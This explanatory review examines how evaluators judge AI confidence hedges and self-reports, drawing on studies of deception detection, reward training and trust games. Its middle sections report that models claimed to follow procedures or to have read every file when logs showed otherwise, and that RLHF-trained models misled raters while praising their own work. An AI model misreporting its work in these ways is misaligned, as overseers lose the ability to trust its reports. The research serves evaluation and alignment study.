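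The exact wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases: 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. "I'm not sure" was also a very common hedge among the chat models in that study, so the models often used a phrase that made people ignore their answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that began with first-person doubt. Those answers also included a full response with linked sources, which may have influenced people more than the opening words.

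### Notices that apply to every answer

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice applies to every answer, so it can lower a user's overall trust but can't help her decide which answers to check. In October 2023, German researchers tested this kind of notice with 508 adults, who all read the same exchange about nanoparticles in sunscreen between a user and a fictional chatbot. Half had first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that this might make its answers worse.

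The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had seen information on the chatbot's sources, but excluding them did not change the results. Trust ratings depended much more on what people already thought of chatbots.

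The two experiments measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that only the hedges work. The sunscreen experiment recorded only ratings, and first-person hedges did not change people's belief in the AI's trustworthiness either. A notice might affect how often people check an answer without changing their opinion of the chatbot. The information about sunscreen was also correct, so it would not have been better for people to find it less credible.

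### When hedges deserve belief

Random hedges are useful in an experiment, but a real user needs to know whether the system hedges more when it is wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises evidence that models tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing doubt, so they hedge little. It cites work from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were. Another study it cites found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which may be when a user most needs to know the odds. The models from 2023 are now old, but the result shows why an evaluator shouldn't assume that "94% sure" means what it would mean from a careful person.

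An AI may raise trust safely by accurately signalling how confident it is. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Radensky and others on a conversational music recommender, in which accurate expressions of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging over-reliance. Choosing a song is a low-stakes decision, and users can judge the result by listening, so the finding may not apply to medical questions or security reviews.

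Hedges can be more informative when they are based on something other than the model's self-assessment. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, built a system that answers questions from retrieved text and computes how similar in meaning the question, the text and the answer are. The simplest version only tells the model to be honest about its certainty, while the fuller versions also give it the similarity scores and an explanation of how to interpret them. Di Scala and colleagues report that the system helps identify uncertain answers and is less prone to agreeing too readily with users. However, a high score means only that an answer resembles the text it came from, so the system may express confidence in a wrong answer if the text is wrong.

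Even an accurate hedge is of limited use if the user can't tell what it refers to. This is especially a problem in long reports, where a single "some details may be incorrect" covers dozens of statements. *U-Lens* (2026) therefore treats locating the uncertain parts of a long response as a separate task, which comes before judging them and deciding what to do about them.

### After a mistake

According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), research on human communication finds that confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility once others discover they were wrong, while hedging can help a speaker stay credible. Mehrotra and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured trust in an AI. Their estimates imply that a wrong answer following a right one lowered trust by about 14 points with the plain version but only 9 with the honesty version.

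Whether the AI deserves this protection depends on what it said beforehand. If it warned that it was unsure about a dish and then got the calories wrong, the mistake gives little reason to doubt its honesty, and the user has already allowed for the risk. But if a general claim to be honest protected it from blame for a mistake it hadn't warned about, users would be slower to notice that it was unreliable. The published comparison doesn't separate these cases.

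An AI can also respond after a mistake by apologising, denying fault or promising to do better. Researchers often divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and these responses could affect each part differently. An apology admits a failure of ability but may make the system seem more honest. A denial might protect its reputation for ability but damage its reputation for integrity if the user has evidence of the mistake. A promise to improve concerns future ability, but breaking it may also damage the system's reputation for integrity. These are predictions about how people would reason, and a single measure of overall trust couldn't test them.

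An AI's behaviour seems to matter a good deal in recovering trust. In the calorie experiment, the plain version of the AI did not apologise, yet its next correct answer restored about two thirds of the trust it had lost. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* describes a compatible result from Albayram and colleagues. After a system made their participants a promise, the participants adjusted their trust to the reliability they observed. People in both experiments could see how well the system performed afterwards. A promise might have a more lasting effect on users who cannot see this.

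Suppose the agent that reviewed the billing service writes, "I'm sorry, I skipped twelve files, listed below. I'll read every file next time." The list is an informative admission because the evaluator can check it against the log and have someone read the missing files. The apology and the promise help her much less. If she signs off on the next review because the agent sounded sorry, she is judging it as she would a colleague.

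## Can evaluators tell a true self-report from a false one?

An evaluator who can't open an agent's log has to judge a claim like "I read every file" from the agent's words. She might look for vagueness or an odd tone, as she would with a colleague whose story sounded wrong. Decades of experiments have measured how well this works between people. Far fewer studies have tested it on AI systems' reports about their own work, and the result of one direct test, by Shin, is easy to misread.

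### How well people catch each other's lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

*Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* points out that judges did better on truths because they tended to answer "true", which they did for about 57% of messages. Someone who answered "true" at random 57% of the time would recognise 57% of truths and 43% of lies. The real judges scored only four percentage points higher on each.

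A verdict from such a judge is weak evidence. The judges called 47% of lies deceptive, but also 39% of truths, so the likelihood ratio is 0.47 / 0.39, or about 1.2. An evaluator who thinks a report is as likely to be false as true, and then judges it to be a lie, should raise the probability that it is false from 50% to about 55%.

These experiments usually contain equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data, partly to see what that even split implies. If the judges kept the same habits but 90% of the statements were lies, they would be right only 48% of the time. The 54% accuracy rate does not carry over to a system whose reports are mostly true or mostly false, as Levine's point about the mix of true and false messages implies.

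Police officers and others who deal with liars at work are not significantly better than anyone else at detecting lies, according to the research that Loconte and colleagues review. Judges reach around 70% accuracy when they use a structured method, such as scoring an account for particular kinds of detail. On one set of interview transcripts, untrained judges averaged 54.7% and experts 59.4%, while machine-learning models reached 69.4% or 77.3%, depending on which features of the text they used.

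Letting people correct the software has not helped. Loconte and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it or adjust its scores. In their own experiment, people's adjustments lowered the software's accuracy or made no difference. An evaluator who overrules an automated check because a report sounds sincere may well reduce accuracy in the same way.

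### What written text gives away

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests two explanations for why people are bad at detecting lies. Judges may rely on the wrong cues, or liars may give off too few cues for anyone to do well. Better training could help evaluators who rely on the wrong cues, but it couldn't make up for a lack of cues. Judges have strong ideas about what lying looks like, and in particular they associate it with an impression of incompetence (r = .59). A language model can write a fluent, well-organised report about files it never opened, so an evaluator who relied on this impression would probably believe the report.

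For written text, *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. The study uses DEFABEL, a collection of written arguments that counts a text as deceptive if its writer argued against their own belief, even if the text is factually accurate. Classifiers that had done well on other collections performed near chance on this one. Linguistic features commonly associated with lying did not correlate significantly with deception either. The study attributes much of the classifiers' earlier success to peculiarities of the datasets.

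The same study tested language models as judges. They classified most of the texts as truthful, and larger models had the same bias. Asking them to reason step by step shifted their judgments towards deceptive. A developer who replaces human evaluators with an LLM judge could therefore get more trusting or more suspicious judgments depending on the prompt, without any gain in accuracy.

These results apply to some self-reports better than others. A DEFABEL argument contains nothing a reader can check to tell whether its writer believes it, and the claim "I am honest" is much the same. But a report on 100 files may describe a specific fault in one file, which an agent that never opened the file would be unlikely to guess. Missing details might expose a false claim to have reviewed every file, even if the report's tone does not.

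### Agreeing to read files one by one

Shin's single-author preprint, from May 2026, tests self-reports of this checkable kind. In the main experiment, six models had to read 50 files individually but also had a tool that could process many in one call. Shin compares what the models said with what they did:

compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the model claims to follow the requested procedure, and the actual rate is the share in which the log shows it did. With the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

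Shin ran the experiment with four wordings. One added that the request came from a senior auditor, another mentioned a deadline the next day, and a third explicitly forbade batch reading. The table gives the percentage of files that each model read individually with these three wordings:

| Model | Batch reading forbidden | Deadline | Senior auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
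| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |

With the default wording, no model read any file individually in any of 60 sessions, although the models claimed to follow the procedure at least 90% of the time. A deadline, which might tempt a person to skip steps, made every model read more files one by one. GPT-4o used the batch tool even when the user had forbidden it.

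The default wording was "check these files", which doesn't by itself rule out a batch call. Shin treats individual reading as part of the task in every version, and the high rate of verbal agreement suggests that the models did receive that instruction. Still, the 0% rate of individual reading is probably partly due to how little the default wording stressed the procedure. A single correction during the session got the models to comply in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it, and removing the batch tools raised individual reading from 0% to about 75%.

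Compliance also depended on the task. The models complied 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision to create an audit trail, but only 4% of the time when they had to find and mask personal data before analysing a file. The masking rate was this low even though that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. This fits Shin's view that training rewards only what raters can see, since raters see a written rationale but not the order of the steps behind an answer. Whatever the cause, a model's good record on audit trails is a poor guide to whether it will keep a promise to mask data. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

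### Fifteen compliant sessions, none recognised

Shin then tested whether people could tell from the text alone when a model had followed the procedure. Ten volunteers without special expertise classified 29 items from the earlier experiments as genuine, partial or false compliance. The log showed at least 90% compliance for 15 of the items. The majority of raters did not correctly identify any of those 15.

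That figure comes from nine of the ten volunteers. The tenth, Rater J, had information about the tool calls, so Shin left this person out of the main analysis. That was the right decision because the experiment tested what people can tell without the log. Rater J put 51.7% of the items (15 of 29) in category A. If category A means genuine compliance, Rater J found the right number of compliant sessions, although Shin does not report whether they were the right ones.

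The nine other raters rarely agreed with one another. Shin measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. For the nine raters it was 0.130, and including Rater J lowers it to 0.074. If chance alone made two raters agree on 40% of items, for example, a kappa of 0.130 would mean they agreed on about 48%. Two raters who disagree can't both be right, so low agreement implies that many judgements were wrong. But high agreement wouldn't have shown that the raters were accurate, because raters who are all misled by the same cue also agree.

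The zero indicates under-trust, because the model did follow the procedure in the 15 sessions and the majority withheld credit from its true reports. Whether the raters also believed false reports depends on how they classified the other 14 items, but Shin does not give those results. The acknowledgements refer readers to an appendix for each rater's judgements, but the appendix contains a review of earlier research.

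Without that breakdown, the result fits two very different groups of raters. "Approve" here means classifying an item as genuine compliance, and the false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that an evaluator approves:

| | Raters who doubt everything | Raters who get everything backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant sessions they approve | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Other sessions they approve | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
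| False positive rate | 0% | 100% |

The first group would never approve a false report, but it would reject a lot of sound work. The second would approve every false report, and reversing its verdicts would perfectly separate true reports from false ones. The real raters were probably somewhere in between, but the published figures aren't enough to tell where.

Shin leans towards over-trust and describes the models' text as successful persuasion, but this is hard to reconcile with the result. Text that persuaded readers a model had complied should have worked in the sessions where the model really had, yet most raters were not persuaded in any of those sessions. The task itself may have contributed to their doubts. Asking people to look for false compliance warns them that some reports are false, and according to truth-default theory, such warnings make people suspicious.

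The score of zero may also come partly from how Shin counted. With three categories, a rater who guesses will pick "genuine" a third of the time. If a majority means at least five of the nine raters, guessing would produce a correct majority on only about 14% of compliant items and would have roughly a 10% chance of producing none in 15. Up to four raters could have been right about every compliant session without changing the score. If a majority means only the most common answer, guessing would miss all 15 less than 1% of the time, so the raters must have leaned away from "genuine".

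The sample is small however it is counted. Shin calculates that the experiment had ample statistical power by counting 261 observations, one for each of nine raters on each of 29 items. But the nine judgements of an item are not independent, because an unusual session affects all of them. Shin acknowledges that expert raters might do better.

### Does information theory rule out detection?

Shin makes a stronger claim as well, that no reader could ever detect the gap from text alone, whether the reader is a person or a language model. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When a reader's judgement depends only on the text, the theorem gives:

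I(behaviour; judgement) ≤ I(behaviour; text)

However skilled the reader is, her judgement can't contain more information about the agent's behaviour than the text does. This sets a limit but doesn't show how high it is. The limit is zero only if the text is statistically unrelated to the behaviour, for instance because agents write the same reports whether or not they followed the procedure.

Suppose that half of an agent's reviews are complete, and that 80% of the complete reviews mention something specific from every file, while 30% of the incomplete ones appear to. An evaluator who believes the detailed reports and doubts the others will be right 75% of the time. Determining whether a review was complete would take one bit of information, and the presence or absence of detail supplies about 0.19 bits, so the inequality holds. The evaluator is still far more accurate than people are at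 detecting each other's lies.

Shin gets from the inequality to the stronger claim by defining the gap in a different way, as the part of the behaviour that the text leaves unexplained:

residual = behaviour − expected behaviour given the text

By definition, this residual averages zero for any given text. But an evaluator mainly wants the other quantity on the right, the expected behaviour given the text, because for a yes-or-no question it is the probability that the agent complied. In the example, that probability is 73% for a detailed report and 22% for one without details. Shin's theorem doesn't limit how useful these probabilities can be.

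The proof also assumes that the residual is statistically independent of the text, which is a much stronger condition. If a complete review scores 1 and an incomplete one scores 0, the residual is either +0.27 or −0.73 for a detailed report, and either +0.78 or −0.22 for a report without details, so it depends on the text. For a yes-or-no behaviour, independence holds only if the text settles the question completely or if every text implies the same probability, which would make the text useless. Unless the text settles the question, then, assuming independence means assuming that the text is useless, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. Shin defends the assumption by arguing that models took shortcuts in the same way however they phrased their agreement. But that could be true of the promise without being true of the rest of the report, which contains the details.

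Shin's figures for LLM judges are also in tension with the claim that the text is useless for judging compliance. Six language models classified the same 29 items from the text and were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, with a best result of 60%. Choosing among the three categories at random would be right 33% of the time. Shin places these judges in a middle band, above the human raters and below automatic scoring of the logs, which was at least 95% accurate. If the text contained no information about compliance, no judge could reliably do better than an uninformed guess, so the claim is false if the middle band is real.

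The band may not be real. Shin calls the figures preliminary, and 33% is too low a bar, because a judge that called every item compliant would be right on 15 of 29, or 52%. The reported 40%, 53% and 60% correspond to six, eight and nine items out of 15, but none matches a whole number out of 29, so they may be the share of compliant sessions that the judges recognised. A judge could score well on that measure by believing most reports, as the language models did with the DEFABEL arguments. Telling whether the judges could distinguish compliant sessions from the rest would again require knowing how many of the other 14 items they approved.

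How much an evaluator can learn from a report also depends on how agents write. In the example, details were a useful sign only because incomplete reviews had fewer of them. If agents learned to include equally convincing details whether or not they had read the files, the evaluator's accuracy would fall to 50%, and reading the reports more closely would not raise it.

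## How do believed self-reports change ratings and training?

Training on evaluators' ratings could teach agents to write convincing but false reports. Suppose two agents review a billing service's code, and each reads 80 of the 100 files. One ends its report with "I read every file", and the other says it read only 80. An evaluator who believes the false claim may prefer that report. A reward model trained on such ratings may then learn to score such claims highly, and training agents with it may make them more common.

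Researchers have measured each of these steps, but mostly in cases where an AI gives wrong answers, writes faulty programs or agrees with users' mistakes. They have much less evidence on an AI's claims about its own work or character.

### Evaluators who know the AI can be wrong

Most raters know that AI systems make mistakes, which might be enough to keep them from trusting the AI too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, using two experiments with difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted them all would have scored 75%.

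In the first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by deferring to the AI every time.

Before the conversation, half of the participants also read arguments the AI had written for both answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. Some participants in both groups caught the AI's mistakes. In 72 cases, a participant ended up with the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had got the chatbot to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot had argued for the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn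 that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that tells a consistent false story.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

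| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting the AI's answer every time | 75% |
| AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| AI's answer, online research and list of points to check | 73% |
| Online research without AI (10 people) | 73% |

Online research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among those who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Their experiment can't rule out that the evidence itself was misleading, since a plausible wrong answer to a hard legal question may be easier to support online than to refute. The ten people who worked without AI, two of whom scored higher than all 106 freelancers, could have helped settle this, but they were few and not randomly assigned.

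Deferring to an AI that is right 75% of the time is a sensible way to answer hard questions but a poor way to rate answers for training. A rater who always deferred would approve every wrong answer along with the right ones, so a reward model could not learn from her ratings to tell them apart.

### When approval rises but correctness does not

Training can also make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two models that were small even for their time, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. People judged answers from before and after the training to 250 questions and 250 programming problems, without knowing which version had produced them.

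The 35 people who evaluated the answers had three minutes for each. The ten students who evaluated the programs had ten minutes, and could run the code and write their own tests. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers.

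| | Questions, reward from similar answers | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the rise in approval did not reflect better work. When the reward came from similar answers, evaluators did worse than chance.

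The students made more mistakes on programs from after the training, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. These programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the few simple tests the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, yet it passed every test the students tried.

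The programming result comes from training on a proxy for human feedback. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the full set. They chose this rule because the students relied on simple tests, and it agreed with the students' verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as the students agreed with one another (r = 0.63). When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less. The problem therefore seems to be a reward that shares the evaluators' weaknesses, rather than reward-based training itself.

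The three-minute limit probably made the evaluators of the answers easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in that time, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. Evaluators with more time might do much better. But someone who judges a file review without seeing the log also has to rely heavily on the model's account.

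### From wrong answers to self-reports

Neither study tested what happens when an AI claims to be honest or cooperative. Applying their results to such claims assumes that raters believe false self-reports roughly as readily as wrong answers, and that believing a self-report makes them prefer the answer that contains it.

The first assumption is plausible because self-reports are often harder to check. The students could run a program and the freelancers could search the web, but neither method would test the claim "I am cooperative". Recchia and colleagues similarly suggest that people who must decide whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned, or to share its developers' goals, may lean towards believing it, because the model is usually right about other things and their employer may be hoping for a favourable verdict.

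The second assumption is less certain. Raters are asked to judge whether an answer is wrong, while a claim of honesty may be one sentence in a page of useful work. A rater might believe the claim but ignore it when choosing between two answers, or find it boastful and prefer the other answer. To find out, researchers would have to add the same sentence to some answers and not to others, and compare the ratings.

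### Claims of finished work

False claims of finished work are common enough to influence training if evaluators reward them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from coding agents' real sessions with developers. In 162 (37%), at least one claim contradicted the agent's records or went beyond what they supported.

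Users react badly when they catch such a claim. Yang and colleagues also studied 286 cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages (median 3). Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction may have been with the broken software rather than the false report.

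These cases include only claims that users noticed. In one, an agent said its change ensured that a set of database tables would exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors as before. If the user had not restarted the server, they would not have complained and might have thanked the agent. Users' reactions can therefore discourage the false claims that users discover, but have no effect on the rest or even encourage them.

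Some evidence suggests that graders have rewarded false claims in practice. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In the file reviews, OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. This does not show that the training had no effect, because nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it.

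Self-praise can also sway automated graders. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, which predicts what an agent's tools will return. During training, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an LLM judge without making the predictions more accurate. They also cite SALMON, in which an assistant learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. These cases come closest to showing the full cycle, in which self-praise earns higher reward and the reward leads to more self-praise, but the rater was software rather than a person.

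Praise alone doesn't always work on an LLM judge. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. A favourable self-report may help only when it comes with a plausible answer.

Agents might also learn to make false claims without ever fooling a grader. Smyth and colleagues point out that if training tasks are easy enough, an agent may always do the work it reports. Doing the work and claiming to have done it then always occur together in training, and they separate only on harder tasks, where the work takes more effort. If this is the main cause, more sceptical raters would not have prevented the problem, because there would have been no false claims for them to catch during training.

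It is also hard to tell whether raters reward the claim or the work behind it. In the file reviews, agents that admitted incomplete coverage missed 77% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, while those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58%. A rater who cared only about the number of defects found would therefore often prefer the dishonest reports, even without believing them. To avoid this problem, Yang and colleagues propose showing an evaluator the same work described in an accurate report, an overstated one and an overly cautious one, so that any difference in the scores would come from the report.

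### Agreement with the user

How raters' preferences shape a model's behaviour is better understood for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites work by Sharma and others which found that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. But it also cites studies suggesting that a system that rarely challenges mistakes comes to seem less trustworthy. A rater could prefer an agreeable answer but trust the system less after a month of such answers, and the usual comparison of two answers records only the initial preference.

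Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned this preference. They used factual questions in which the user expresses a false belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and gave the corrections a higher average score on the rest.

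They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less sycophantic on the others. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore also strengthens honest behaviour where the reward model scores it higher, so it is not harmful in itself. The experiment used reward models that were already trained, so it does not show how much of their bias towards agreement came from human raters.

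Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the question's mistake. They did not test this. If the same is true of self-reports, a user who hopes that the agent has finished would be a worse judge of its claim to be "all done" than someone with no stake in the task.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

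A preference that is barely noticeable in any single rating can have a large effect after training. In an invented example, a model ends 10% of its answers with the line "I checked this carefully", and raters like the line a little. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

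The difference in reward between two answers then equals the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the higher-reward answer is preferred. If the line adds 0.2 to an answer's reward, that answer is preferred in 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%, of comparisons with otherwise equal answers.

During training, developers usually raise the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The size of the penalty is written β, and the best possible result under this rule is:

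new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the line by exp(0.2 / 0.05), or about 54.6. The odds rise from 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.111, to about 6.07. A preference that changes only one choice in twenty therefore raises the line's probability from 10% to about 86%.

If a careful model and a careless one both began at 10% and raters could not tell them apart, both would reach about 86%, so the line would not help an evaluator distinguish them.

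The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| β | Frequency of the line after training |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 1 | 12% |

It also rests on several assumptions that real training may not meet:

- The reward model learns the preference exactly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 55 to 45 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need nearly 800 comparisons between answers that differ only in the line.
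- The answers with the line are otherwise as good as those without it. If they scored 0.2 lower for other reasons, the line would become no more common.
- Training continues until it reaches the best possible result. Developers may stop well before that.
- Raters keep liking the line. They might tire of it once it appears in most answers, and new ratings would then reduce the reward.

Occasional checks could weaken the effect considerably. Suppose the line is always false, and raters check the log in a random tenth of comparisons. When they check, the answer with the line loses 90% of the time. Overall, it then wins about 50.5% of comparisons instead of 55%, and after training with β = 0.05 the line appears in only 14% of answers.

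Predictable checks would be much less effective. Suppose raters always check the same recognisable tenth of the answers that contain the line and never check the others. Training would then remove the line from those answers and promote it in the rest. Its overall frequency would still reach about 85%, even though its average reward would be slightly negative. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that average reward predicts the direction of change only when training pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, the direction depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers.

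### When distrust teaches silence

Distrust can have an equally large effect. If raters dislike the line "I checked this carefully" and including it lowers by 0.2 the log-odds that a response is preferred, the same training reduces the line's frequency from 10% to about 0.2%. A reward model given only the text would penalise the line even when it is true. A model that had checked its work would then learn not to say so, leaving evaluators no claim to compare with the log.

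Raters can be this sceptical. The majority verdict of Shin's volunteers did not recognise any compliant session as compliant. Shin did not train a model on these verdicts, so their effect on later reports is an inference. But if a developer had used the verdicts as rewards, a model would have gained little by following the procedure and truthfully reporting that it had.

Help with checking can also make people distrust correct answers. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers who received the list of points to look up were less persuaded by the AI's right answers than the other freelancers were, but just as persuaded by its wrong ones. This finding was exploratory, and the list lowered accuracy only in the first of the two groups recruited, so it may not hold elsewhere.

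An automated checker can make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues built one that compares each claim in an agent's report with the agent's records, and about 9% of its alarms were about claims that human annotators had accepted. In one case, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before and the command had succeeded, but the checker objected because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. An agent penalised for this might learn to confirm its results, which would be useful, or to stop mentioning them.

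Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding an explanatory label in seven places when it had missed one. An accurate correction would say that it had updated six places and missed the seventh. Deleting the whole claim would also remove the error, but the user would no longer know what the agent had done.

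A developer who counted only false claims in the file reviews would rate Grok 4.6 as far more honest than Claude Opus 5, although Grok's users were less likely to learn that files had gone unread. Grok falsely claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models that Smyth and colleagues tested. But it did not mention the unread files in another 66%, and admitted to them in 24%. Claude made false claims in 59% of its incomplete reviews and admitted to the unread files in the other 41%.

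## What brings evaluators' trust closer to how the system behaves?

An evaluator who sees only an agent's report may approve false claims or reject true ones. Researchers have tried telling people which of their partners are machines, telling them how often an AI adviser is right, and comparing agents' reports with records of their work. OpenAI has tried to make the reports more accurate. These remedies are hard to rank because each study measured something different, such as which partners people chose, how many answers they got right, or how often a model admitted a fault.

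### Learning which partners are machines

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people in the UK and the US. Participants played in groups of five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots based on GPT-4o, given the rules but no instructions on strategy.

In each round, a selector received 10 points and met two candidates. She could send both the same question and read their replies, many of which promised a particular return. She then kept her points or invested them in one candidate, who received three times as much and returned between 0 and 30 points. After choosing, she said how much she expected each candidate to return, and then saw what both had decided. The pairings changed every round, so she could learn about kinds of candidate but not build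 a relationship with one.

In the first experiment, participants in the mixed groups did not know that any candidates were bots:

| | Human candidates | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Average points returned | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| Average return that selectors expected | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Share of rounds in which selectors chose them | 45% | 41% |

The bots returned far more than people did (d = 2.57, about two and a half standard deviations, measured across groups), but selectors chose bots no more often than people and underestimated the bots' returns by 5.4 points. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two experiments, reports that selectors' expectations of human candidates were about right in the first round but too high by the last, when they expected 13.7 points from people who returned 9.7.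 Selectors seem to have attributed the bots' generosity to people and people's broken promises to the bots.

Selectors would have chosen better by looking at reply length. The bots' replies averaged 120 characters and people's averaged 48, so a selector who always picked the longer reply would have found the more profitable candidate in 76% of rounds. Real selectors found that candidate in only 63% of rounds, even in the second half of the game.

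In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups an icon showed which ones were. With the icons, selectors avoided the bots at first and later preferred them:

| | First two rounds | Second half of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Selectors chose a bot | 36% | 54% |
| Selectors chose a person | 53% | 39% |
| Effect size (d) for bots against people | −0.59 | 0.57 |

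In the first two rounds, selectors expected slightly more from bots than from people, although the difference was not significant. Their early avoidance of bots therefore did not come from low expectations. This pattern resembles the machine penalty in experiments where people expected an AI to cooperate but still treated it worse than a person.

With the icons, selectors also learned to expect bots to return what they had promised and people to return less, which was broadly how each group behaved. This is direct evidence that people can learn how far to believe what an AI says it will do. The two differences in the table were each only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.045), but the same reversal appeared in a third experiment with 18 rounds instead of 10.

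Experience was less useful without labels. In the long games, selectors who couldn't see who was a bot also ended up choosing bots more often than people (50% against 41%). But as they chose people less, they increasingly kept their points, whereas selectors who saw the labels moved their investments to bots. People who are disappointed and can't tell which partners are reliable may trust everyone less.

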